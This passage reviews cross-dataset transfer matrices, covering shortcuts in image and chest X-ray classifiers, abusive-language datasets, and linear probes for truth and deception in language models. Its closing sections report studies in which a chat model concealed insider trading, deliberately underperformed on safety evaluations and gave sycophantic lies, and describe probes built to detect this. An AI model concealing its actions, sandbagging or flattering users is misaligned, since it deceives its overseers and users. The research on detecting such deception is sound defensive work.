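Tommasi and colleagues object to percent drop for another reason, which is that a ratio hides the self score. A 75% drop from a self score of 100 means something different from a 75% drop from 25. They propose the measure

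CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(self − mean elsewhere)/100))

where values above 0.5 indicate bias. The measure depends only on the difference between the two scores. That difference can't exceed 100 points, so CD can't exceed 0.73, although they describe values near 1 as a sign of strong bias. It also doesn't correct for easy test sets. The ImageNet "person" classifier would get 0.47, which again suggests no bias.

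Percent drop and CD can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a new method helped. Tommasi and colleagues trained classifiers for 40 object categories, first on counts of small local patterns and then on DeCAF features, which are activations from a late layer of a neural network trained on ImageNet photographs. When the classifiers were trained on Caltech256, DeCAF raised the self score from 25 to 73 and the mean transfer score from 12 to 38. Percent drop fell from 51.5% to 47.9%, while CD rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Each statistic reflects a real change, since the transfer score and the gap between the two scores both roughly tripled, but reporting the two scores themselves is clearer than reporting either statistic.

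Deeper features helped some categories far more than others. A car classifier trained on MSRCORID scored 9.7 on ETH80 with the older features and 93.8 with DeCAF, and transfer in the other direction rose to 90.9. Cows, which vary more in shape and posture, gained much less. The classifier trained on ETH80 cows scored 90.1 on its own test set and 5.3 on MSRCORID. Tommasi and colleagues suggest that detailed features may even make some biases worse, because they capture more of what distinguishes one collection from another.

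A classifier trained on ImageNet with DeCAF features did almost as well on Caltech256 as on ImageNet, but Tommasi and colleagues point out that the network behind those features had itself been trained on ImageNet. Anyone who builds a matrix on top of a pretrained model has to consider that the model may already have been trained on data from some of the rows or columns.

ImageNet's labels also caused problems, because each photograph has only one label even if it shows several things, and many of the photographs include people. A classifier trained on Caltech256 often labelled ImageNet's umbrellas and laptops as people. These count as errors in the matrix, although a person may well have been in the picture.

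### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The same test has a more practical use with medical scans, because a hospital that buys a diagnostic program usually didn't supply its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied chest X-rays from three sources: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. They used the Indiana images, which included only 39 cases of pneumonia, purely for testing. The cells below are AUROC.

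| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Both single-hospital networks did significantly worse at the other hospital than at their own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the confidence intervals there extend about 0.08 on either side, so the test could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

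The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.733 on NIH's X-rays and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. It did clearly better only when the two test sets were combined, where it scored 0.931 (bottom row). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai data and 1.2% of the NIH data, so about 91% of all positives but only 20% of all negatives came from Mount Sinai. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.861.

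Zech and colleagues compare the network's self score of 0.931 on the pooled test set with its 0.815 in Indiana and report a significant loss. However, 0.815 is the highest of the three scores in the Indiana column, so the loss is better evidence that the pooled test set inflated the self score than that pooled training harmed transfer.

To use this cue, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do that, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But it could also identify the source with at least 95% certainty from most individual regions of an NIH image, so cropping out the token wouldn't remove the cue.

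The same problem arose within Mount Sinai. A network could distinguish inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatient X-rays (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours.

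These results show only that networks could exploit the hospital. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets from the same two sources, varying only the pneumonia rate at each hospital. Each set contained 10,000 patients from each hospital and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
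|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on new patients from the same two hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana, where that information was useless. When the diagnosis was equally common at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on their new patients and 0.732 in Indiana. The rise at the two hospitals is well established, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because the intervals for the five networks overlap, and the reported tests compare each network's scores in the two settings rather than one network with another.

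The original difference in rates had more than one cause. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two used. This rule may have strengthened the hospital cue, so even in this well-studied case it is hard to distinguish the effect of label disagreement from that of the shortcut.

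### COVID-19, where source and diagnosis coincided

Many early datasets for detecting COVID-19 took all their positives from one source and all their negatives from another, so a classifier could get a perfect score just by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built one dataset this way, from 408 positive images gathered from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their other dataset, which was meant to be fairer, took both positives and negatives from the Valencia region of Spain, although from different periods and partly different hospitals.

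They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both, which gives a two-by-two matrix. The networks did well on held-out images from their own dataset. Those trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish data, and those trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks did no better, so model size was not the cause. The labels were another possible cause, because images in publications are more likely to show visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, so this kind of label disagreement is an unlikely cause.

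DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the position of the shoulders. The team also trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive and vice versa, and the altered images usually fooled the classifiers. That result alone would not prove a shortcut, because the network altered real signs of disease in the lungs as well as markers and borders.

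Editing the images by hand gave direct evidence of shortcuts. Swapping the left-right markers between one positive and one negative image raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects in nearly all of 1,000 trials. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised its log-odds by 6.57.

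Even good external performance would not have ruled out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient position were similar in both datasets, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If such a property is related to the diagnosis in both datasets, a classifier that relies on it transfers well. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They inferred this from the half of performance lost on external data and from the shortcuts that could transfer, and did not measure the share directly.

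*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes how to check a dataset for specific cues before training a diagnostic model. Each "detective" is a classifier that responds to one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and an AUROC away from 0.5 means that the property differs between positive and negative cases. The detectives found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Finding no cues does not rule out those for which nobody has built a detective. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases, which deals with the cause of the shortcuts.

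### Chest X-rays since then

Larger datasets and newer networks have not removed the problem. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of neural network on each of four public collections. They averaged the results over six labels, including pneumonia, enlarged heart and "no finding". Each cell below gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the seven networks.

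| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.74–0.85 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.54–0.88 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50–0.58 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.49–0.86 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.72–0.90 |
| PadChest | 0.53–0.65 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.92–0.94 |

No network trained on another dataset scored above 0.65 on CheXpert, while networks trained on CheXpert itself reached 0.85. Some pairs of datasets transfer well in only one direction, but ChestX-ray14 (the NIH collection) and PadChest transfer well in both, with scores of at least 0.72.

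Scores also varied widely between networks. Those trained on MIMIC-CXR scored from 0.49 to 0.86 on PadChest, although most had similar self scores. Rafferty and Rajan used one random seed throughout, so these differences could come from the type of network or from chance in training. They also kept only 48 PadChest images with a collapsed lung. A test portion of one tenth would contain about five of these, yet that condition has the same weight in the average as the others.

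Different labelling rules can't fully explain the poor transfer. The same program labelled MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert by extracting diagnoses from written reports, yet transfer from MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert was close to chance. The loss was much larger than Zech and colleagues found between their hospitals, and with only one run per cell, I would be cautious about attributing all of it to shortcuts. The labels are also doubtful. One report with no findings that suggested pneumonia was still labelled "pneumonia", and two radiologists disagreed with many of the labels in a sample from the two collections.

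*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) still describes transfer between institutions as difficult. It reports performance scores alongside probes that test whether a model's features reveal an image's source.

Even a flawless transfer matrix would not reveal some medical shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so drains are common in X-rays of the condition at any hospital. A classifier that detects drains could transfer well and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Finding this shortcut requires labels for the drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The paper's own probes of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text,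 showed a much smaller gap, scoring 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But for patients without a collapsed lung, the drain labels came from another classifier. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found that three were labelled "no drain" but contained one.

### Abusive language

Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts, so researchers building text datasets often search for topics or words that tend to attract it. *Detection of Abusive Language: the Problem of Biased Datasets* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined a widely used set of tweets labelled for racism and sexism. Words such as "football" and "commentator" were strongly associated with abuse in this set, because the search had picked up many sexist tweets about women who comment on sport. A few accounts had also written most of the abusive tweets, so a classifier could do well by learning their style.

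Wiegand and colleagues found that scores on popular datasets fell considerably in more realistic tests. The drop was largest for datasets built by topic search, especially those with a lot of implicit abuse. This makes sense because an insult without offensive words gives a classifier little to learn from except the topic.

Datasets also define abusive language differently. Some count any obscene or insulting post as positive, while others require an attack on a group, such as a religious or ethnic minority. *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2021) mapped the categories of nine English datasets onto a common scheme and compared 1,698 classifiers within and across datasets. Classifiers trained on broad categories such as "toxic" or "offensive" transferred better than those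 trained on "hate speech". Classifiers that did well on their own dataset were more likely to transfer, and the share of unfamiliar words in the test data also mattered.

A common scheme makes the category names match, but it doesn't change how the original labellers applied them. The effect of their decisions is hard to distinguish from that of a topic shortcut. In an invented test set that illustrates the problem, the labellers counted 100 attacks on groups as hate, but not the 100 personal insults or the 300 harmless posts.

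Suppose one classifier was trained on a dataset that counted both kinds of insult as positives, and that it learned this concept perfectly. It gives all 200 insults the same high score and all the harmless posts the same low score. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.875. Another classifier learned only to flag posts that mention immigrants. If it flags 80 of the 100 attacks on groups and 20 of the other 400 posts, its AUROC is also 0.875.

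The matrix would show the same number for a classifier with no shortcut and one that relies only on a shortcut, but their errors would differ. The first classifier's false alarms are all personal insults, which a person could relabel under the training dataset's definition, removing the apparent errors. Relabelling wouldn't remove all of the second classifier's errors, because it would also flag a harmless post about an immigrant's new restaurant. Existing datasets may contain too few harmless posts of that kind to reveal the difference, in which case somebody has to write or collect them.

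## Matrices for probes of truth

Researchers who study truth in language models usually start with a linear probe that separates true from false statements on one dataset. The probe may have found a general representation of truth, or only a feature that correlates with truth in its training data. Because true and false statements are easy to write, researchers can test this by building datasets in which a suspected cue no longer correlates with truth.

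Early results were discouraging. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that a probe which worked on ordinary statements failed on statements containing the word "not".

### True statements and likely text

Likelihood is the most obvious property that a probe could detect instead of truth. A language model learns to predict text, so its activations carry information about how probable a piece of text is, and true statements are often more probable than false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used negation to separate the two properties. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns France a higher probability than any other country, although that ending makes the statement false. The table gives the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that this model assigns to it.

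| Dataset | Example of a true statement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in Poland. | −0.63 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "imaginar" means "to imagine". | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | −0.89 |

Marks and Tegmark also removed some smaller cues. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be false than any other. Another dataset joins two city statements with "and". Each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, so the whole statement is true half the time.

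To test how a likelihood detector would perform, they collected 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart were accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where likelihood and truth are opposed. In the 70B model, probes trained on truth often transferred well to the negated statements, so they can't have relied on likelihood alone. Wording doesn't explain that success either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on the words of the plain city statements is right on just 35% of the negated ones.

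Transfer still failed between some closely related datasets. A probe trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" correctly classified only 7% of "x is smaller than y" statements in the 13B model, and 55% in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark explain such reversals with two features, one that correlates with truth in both datasets and another whose correlation with truth changes sign between them. For the city statements, the second feature might be "close association", which links Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not". Datasets A and D in the two-feature example are related in the same way.

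The example also suggests a remedy, training on both datasets together. In the two larger models, probes trained on "larger" and "smaller" statements combined classified more than 95% of the translations correctly with each of three fitting methods Marks and Tegmark used. Adding negated city statements to the plain ones also helped, mainly on negated translations. But Marks later said in a forum discussion that adding negated statements usually made transfer to plain statements slightly worse in the 13B model. This is what one would expect if the probe stopped using a cue that helped on plain statements.

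Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the directions they found. They gave it a few translations labelled TRUE or FALSE and then an unlabelled one, and shifted its activations along a probe's direction. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse, and 0 means no change. In the 13B model, the direction between the average activations for true and false city statements had effects of 0.77 and 0.90. The direction found by logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well.

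The direction from the likely and unlikely endings had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, nearly as large as some of the effects for truth. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the translations, so this experiment could not separate them well. Repeating it on negated translations would have been more informative.

All of these statements are simple and uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes might therefore detect what people commonly believe, or what is easy to verify, instead of truth.

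### The same probe at different layers

Marks and Tegmark noticed that the conflict between plain and negated city statements depends on the layer. In early layers of the 13B model, true and false statements separate along opposite directions in the two datasets. These directions are roughly at right angles in later layers and align in still later ones.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this effect in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on plain city statements at each of its 32 layers. The self score was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, an almost complete reversal. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers transferred well.

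Self scores give no reason to choose layer 15 over layer 5, but that choice determines whether the value in the transfer cell is near 0 or near 1. Choosing the layer by transfer score would be unfair for the reasons given earlier, so it is better to report the matrix at several layers.

Poulis and colleagues also compared two directions, a general one that tracks truth regardless of negation and one that reverses when the statement contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations and the general direction for about 10%. Their shares are equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominates by the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had earlier described truth as a two-dimensional space spanned by these directions. Poulis and colleagues argue that this description captures a transition at the layer Bürger's team happened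 to study.

No layer was best for every task. Probes for arithmetic and for counting cities in a list became accurate at much later layers than probes for single facts, and transfer weakened as the tasks required more steps. One task was to judge whether exactly two of two listed cities were in a given country. The model can solve this by checking each fact, without counting, and probes for it became accurate about as early as probes for single facts.

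### Eighteen datasets from three papers

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (mishajw, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a much larger matrix. It covers eight algorithms for finding a probe, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, which makes about 1,500 probes and 25,000 evaluations. Some datasets contain factual statements. Others pair a text with a claim about it, such as a film review and a claim that the review is positive, so "true" often means that the claim fits the text.

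To compare datasets of different difficulty, mishajw divided each score by a reference accuracy. For each test dataset, the reference is the test accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset, with the algorithm and layer chosen on separate validation data. Thus

recovered accuracy = accuracy of the transferred probe / reference accuracy

with a cap at 100%. Probes from the early layers did poorly. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the reference accuracy. The best recovered 92.8% on average, and it came from a dataset about the topics of encyclopedia entries.

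Readers of the post doubted the measure, and one thought that a random probe would get 100% and asked whether the measure favoured ineffective probes. The author, mishajw, replied that the reference came from the best probe for each dataset, so a random probe would probably do badly. mishajw had also checked the reference accuracies and found them sensible, but had not included them in the post.

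The reply answers the claim about 100%, but a probe can still score well on this measure by guessing. If guessing is right 50% of the time and the best probe trained on the dataset is right 62.5% of the time, a transferred probe that has learned nothing recovers 50/62.5, or 80%. The problem is smaller on easy datasets. For the city statements joined by "and", where the reference accuracy is 99.3%, a probe needs 79.4% accuracy to recover 80%, though that is still only about 60% of the possible gain over guessing.

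Guessing alone is unlikely to explain the headline figure of 36%. Five of the datasets come from Marks and Tegmark, who report accuracies above 97% on all of them for probes trained on the same data. If the reference accuracies in the forum study were that high, a guessing probe would recover only about half of the reference accuracy on those five. It could average 80% overall only if the reference accuracies on the other 13 were around 55%. The 36% is therefore some evidence of transfer, but we can't tell how much without the reference accuracies. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing would make the result clearer. The chance level needs to be measured, because *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that random probes beat 50%, at least in the setting it examined.

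Unlike the average, the matrix shows that the datasets fall into three clusters, one for each source paper. Each paper used its own prompt format. The first format shows a text with two choices and then states one of them. The second asks a question, gives an answer and ends with the words "The probability of the answer being plausible is". The third, from Marks and Tegmark, uses plain statements.

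Every probe in *How well do truth probes generalise?* takes its activations from the last token. In most of the datasets, that token completes the claim and so makes it true or false. In the second format, the last token belongs to the phrase added after the claim. mishajw suggests that a probe could therefore learn to recognise truth only at the point where the model computes it.

The clusters make prompt format a likely explanation, but the three papers' datasets also differ in difficulty, subject and number of possible answers. Putting the same questions into all three formats would isolate the effect of format. If scores still fell whenever the format changed, format would be the cause.

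To check whether the probes had learned only likelihood, mishajw used TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting but false answers. By this test, 94.6% of the probes that recovered more than 80% had learned something beyond likelihood. A reader objected that some of TruthfulQA's labels are debatable, and mishajw doubted that the dataset could separate truth from what people believe.

### Correct answers to seven kinds of question

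Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) drew a much more negative conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They asked language models questions from seven datasets, had another model judge whether each answer was correct, and trained probes to predict that judgement from the activations at the end of the answer. Three of the datasets cover general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), and the others cover reading comprehension, biology, simple arithmetic and longer mathematical word problems.

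Probes transferred between the general knowledge datasets, while biology and mathematics were isolated. For most pairs of datasets, the transferred probe's AUROC was well below that of a probe trained on the test task. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. Two other models, an earlier layer and another token position gave similar results.

Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For most pairs it was below 0.5. Pairs with more similar directions also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. When the researchers forced the probes to use as few of the 3,584 activation values as possible, the probes remained accurate, but those for different tasks used almost entirely different values, with most pairs sharing fewer than 15%.

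The last result is weaker evidence than it looks. If many activation values carry the same information, a probe limited to a few values can use any of them. Two probes could then use different values even though both tasks depend on a common signal.

Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh also gave much lower scores than training on the seventh. The best weighted sum Azizian and colleagues found of the six other probes scored lower on the target task than the target's own probe. A more complex classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

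But a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks performed only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, and adding the specialised probes' weights worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues take this as further evidence of orthogonality, because they expect overlapping directions to interfere with each other when added. But adding seven copies of the same direction would also produce a good probe, so this result does not show whether the directions are orthogonal or shared.

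The researchers tried to keep probes from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers on unfamiliar tasks. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average. A more cautious method reduced this to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of correct answers, compared with 52% for ordinary probes.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues, whose *Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* treats failed transfer as weak evidence against a general representation, tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements of five types:

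- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model states whether an action is wrong

Self scores were above 0.95, and probes trained on one type transferred well to the others. The researchers chose the layer and other settings by average transfer score across these same types, which inflates the scores somewhat. The good transfer could also partly reflect a shared artefact of how the false statements were written. For every type but the ethical one, a language model wrote true statements and then turned them into false ones, sometimes by inserting "not". Ying and colleagues asked for varied changes to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that statements written by a model may contain spurious features.

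Two further datasets contain a different kind of lie. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions without any context, then asked again with an invented expert's biography and preferred answer added. They counted a reply as a sycophantic lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. In the matching honest example, the expert preferred the model's original answer and the model repeated it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot use agreement as a shortcut.

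Probes trained on the five types of truth did little better than chance on these lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The model was sycophantic on only 8.5% of the questions, and less often when its confidence in its original answer was high.

The other dataset reverses the relation between falsehood and lying. The user tells the model, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label the true ones as lies. A probe that detected literal falsehood would rank the statements backwards and score close to 0, while a probe that detected violated expectations would score close to 1. The probes trained on the five types behaved like neither, scoring near 0.55.

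A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five types. Its ranking was reversed, so changing the probe's sign would raise the score to 0.72. The probe had evidently learned something related to literal truth, but from labels that mark truth as a lie. The low score is therefore largely due to a label disagreement that the researchers built in, and should not be counted as a failure to represent truth.

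The joint training mentioned earlier used all these datasets, plus examples of deception from earlier work. The resulting probe did about as well on held-out examples from each dataset as the probe trained only on that dataset.

### Why one cosine predicts transfer and another does not

Ying and colleagues also compared the directions of their probes, but argue that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong measure. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 200. Differences between two probes in the remaining dimensions lower their cosine similarity but have little effect on either probe's scores.

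Suppose there are only two activation values, independent of each other, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) rank the examples almost identically because the second value hardly varies, even though the cosine between their weights, −0.8, suggests that they are nearly opposite.

The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this. Let w_A and w_B be the weights of the two probes and Σ the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activation values vary and how they vary together. Then

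cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / ( √(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B) )

In the example it is 0.998. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test examples, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores.

For each cell of their matrix, Ying and colleagues calculated this cosine between the transferred probe and the probe trained on the test dataset. A linear fit explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

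Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the fit is so close. Their explanation assumes equally common classes with normally distributed scores, and d is again the gap between the class averages in standard deviations. If the test dataset's own probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are essentially the same as the labels. The cosine is then the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels, which is d/√(4 + d²). AUROC is Φ(d/√2), so both measures depend only on d.

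| d | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both columns level off as d grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. This nearly linear relation held in three models, at several layers, and for classifiers of gender, topic and sentiment as well as truth, with R² always above 0.93. R² fell to 0.79 when the researchers replaced the test dataset's own probe with the direction between class averages.

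This makes the 0.98 less surprising. The cosine expresses the transfer score geometrically, and calculating it requires labelled examples from the test dataset, which would be enough to measure the AUROC directly. The cosine can't show whether two probes agree because they detect truth or because they share a shortcut.

### Removing directions one at a time

To show that general and narrow directions coexist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across the datasets. After removing the general directions, and others shared by groups of datasets, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. These probes still worked well on their own datasets but were mostly close to chance on the others.

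The second result follows partly from the procedure. Once the shared directions are gone, any direction that still predicts the labels is likely to be specific to one dataset, and it may not concern truth. For instance, a pattern of phrasing in the fictional statements would produce a direction that works only on fiction. Ying and colleagues call a direction a truth direction if it predicts the truth labels, so a dataset artefact can qualify.

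A second method, LEACE, changes the activations so that no linear classifier can predict the labels of a chosen dataset. Erasing one type of truth lowered the scores of probes for that type to chance, while probes trained on the other types kept their perfect self scores. Transfer between the remaining types became uneven, with some cells still high and others at chance. From these changes, the researchers estimated that most of the shared information lies in directions common to three to six datasets. The estimate assumes that the contributions of different directions are additive.

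They also tested whether the directions affect a model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, they shifted the activations along each direction and compared the probability of the right answer to a factual question with that of a wrong answer of the same kind. The narrow directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and most of the narrow directions came from factual data similar to the test questions. The narrow direction for sycophancy lowered the odds more than the general direction did. A direction that is useful for detecting falsehood across datasets may therefore have little effect on which answer the model gives.

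### Before and after a model becomes a chatbot

Ying and colleagues compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with chat models, which are trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the 8B and 70B Llama base models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.59 and 0.62, respectively.

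Ying and colleagues suggest that the further training moves the model's representation of sycophancy away from its representations of other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models flatter their users. Their comparison does not test that explanation, because they did not change the representation to see whether the flattery changed too. In the Qwen models, the difference in alignment appeared only when the researchers regularized the probes more strongly, which discourages large weights. The difference may therefore depend partly on which of several workable directions the fitting procedure selects.

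### Where the two papers disagree

The results conflict partly because the papers label different things. Azizian and colleagues predict whether a model's own answer is correct. A model that slips in a long calculation may have no internal sign that the result is false, so the probe has to rely on signs of difficulty, which could well differ between arithmetic and biology. Most of the statements in the other paper are well-known facts or simple falsehoods, and its sycophantic lies contradict an answer the model gave without pressure. So probes could transfer between the five types of truth but not between the seven question tasks, without either result being wrong.

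The two teams also disagree about geometry. Ying and colleagues reply that the correlation of 0.59 between cosine and transfer is only moderate because Azizian and colleagues used the ordinary cosine. This is a good reason to distrust near-orthogonality as evidence of separate representations, but it does not explain the poor transfer, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

Both papers accept that many directions work only on particular datasets, but they disagree about whether a general direction also exists. Azizian and colleagues conclude that the different geometries of truth are "irreconcilable", while Ying and colleagues say that general and narrow directions coexist. Each team nevertheless found that a single probe trained on all of the team's datasets can work well on all of them.

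Joint training can't show whether a general truth feature exists, because a sum of narrow directions can look like a general one. For example, two datasets might each encode the label in a different one of two activation values, with the other value constant. The two probes then have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), their cosine is zero, and each scores 0.5 on the other's dataset. A joint probe with weights (1, 1) matches each probe on its own dataset, even though no general feature exists. It would score 0.5 on a third dataset that encodes truth in a third value.

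Testing on an unseen dataset separates the two accounts better. Azizian and colleagues found substantial losses on this test after training on six tasks. Ying and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer to other tasks, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that joint training on three datasets improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models it tested. Six tasks may have been too few, or models may have no common representation of whether their own answers are correct. Training probes on dozens of question-answering tasks, with answers labeled for correctness, and testing them on types of task left out of training would help decide between these explanations.

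## Matrices for probes of deception

False statements are not always lies, and true statements can be used to deceive. Researchers therefore train deception probes on a model's behaviour in situations where it has a reason or an instruction to mislead someone. Because each situation needs its own script, such as a trader's report or a multiple-choice exam, two deception datasets usually differ in format as well as in the kind of deception.

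### Simple lies in training, realistic ones in testing

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two simple datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained replies to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic behaviour by the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which concealed insider trading in one scenario and deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging) in another.

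The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless judged this insufficient for a robust defence.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe training a probe on contrasting instructions. The researchers write a factual statement as the reply and place it after an instruction to pretend to be honest and, separately, after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. It is not given the last five tokens, so it cannot simply rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. The reply is identical in both cases, but the probe can use anything that the instruction changes in the activations, which may include an intention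 to deceive or only a trace of the instruction's wording.

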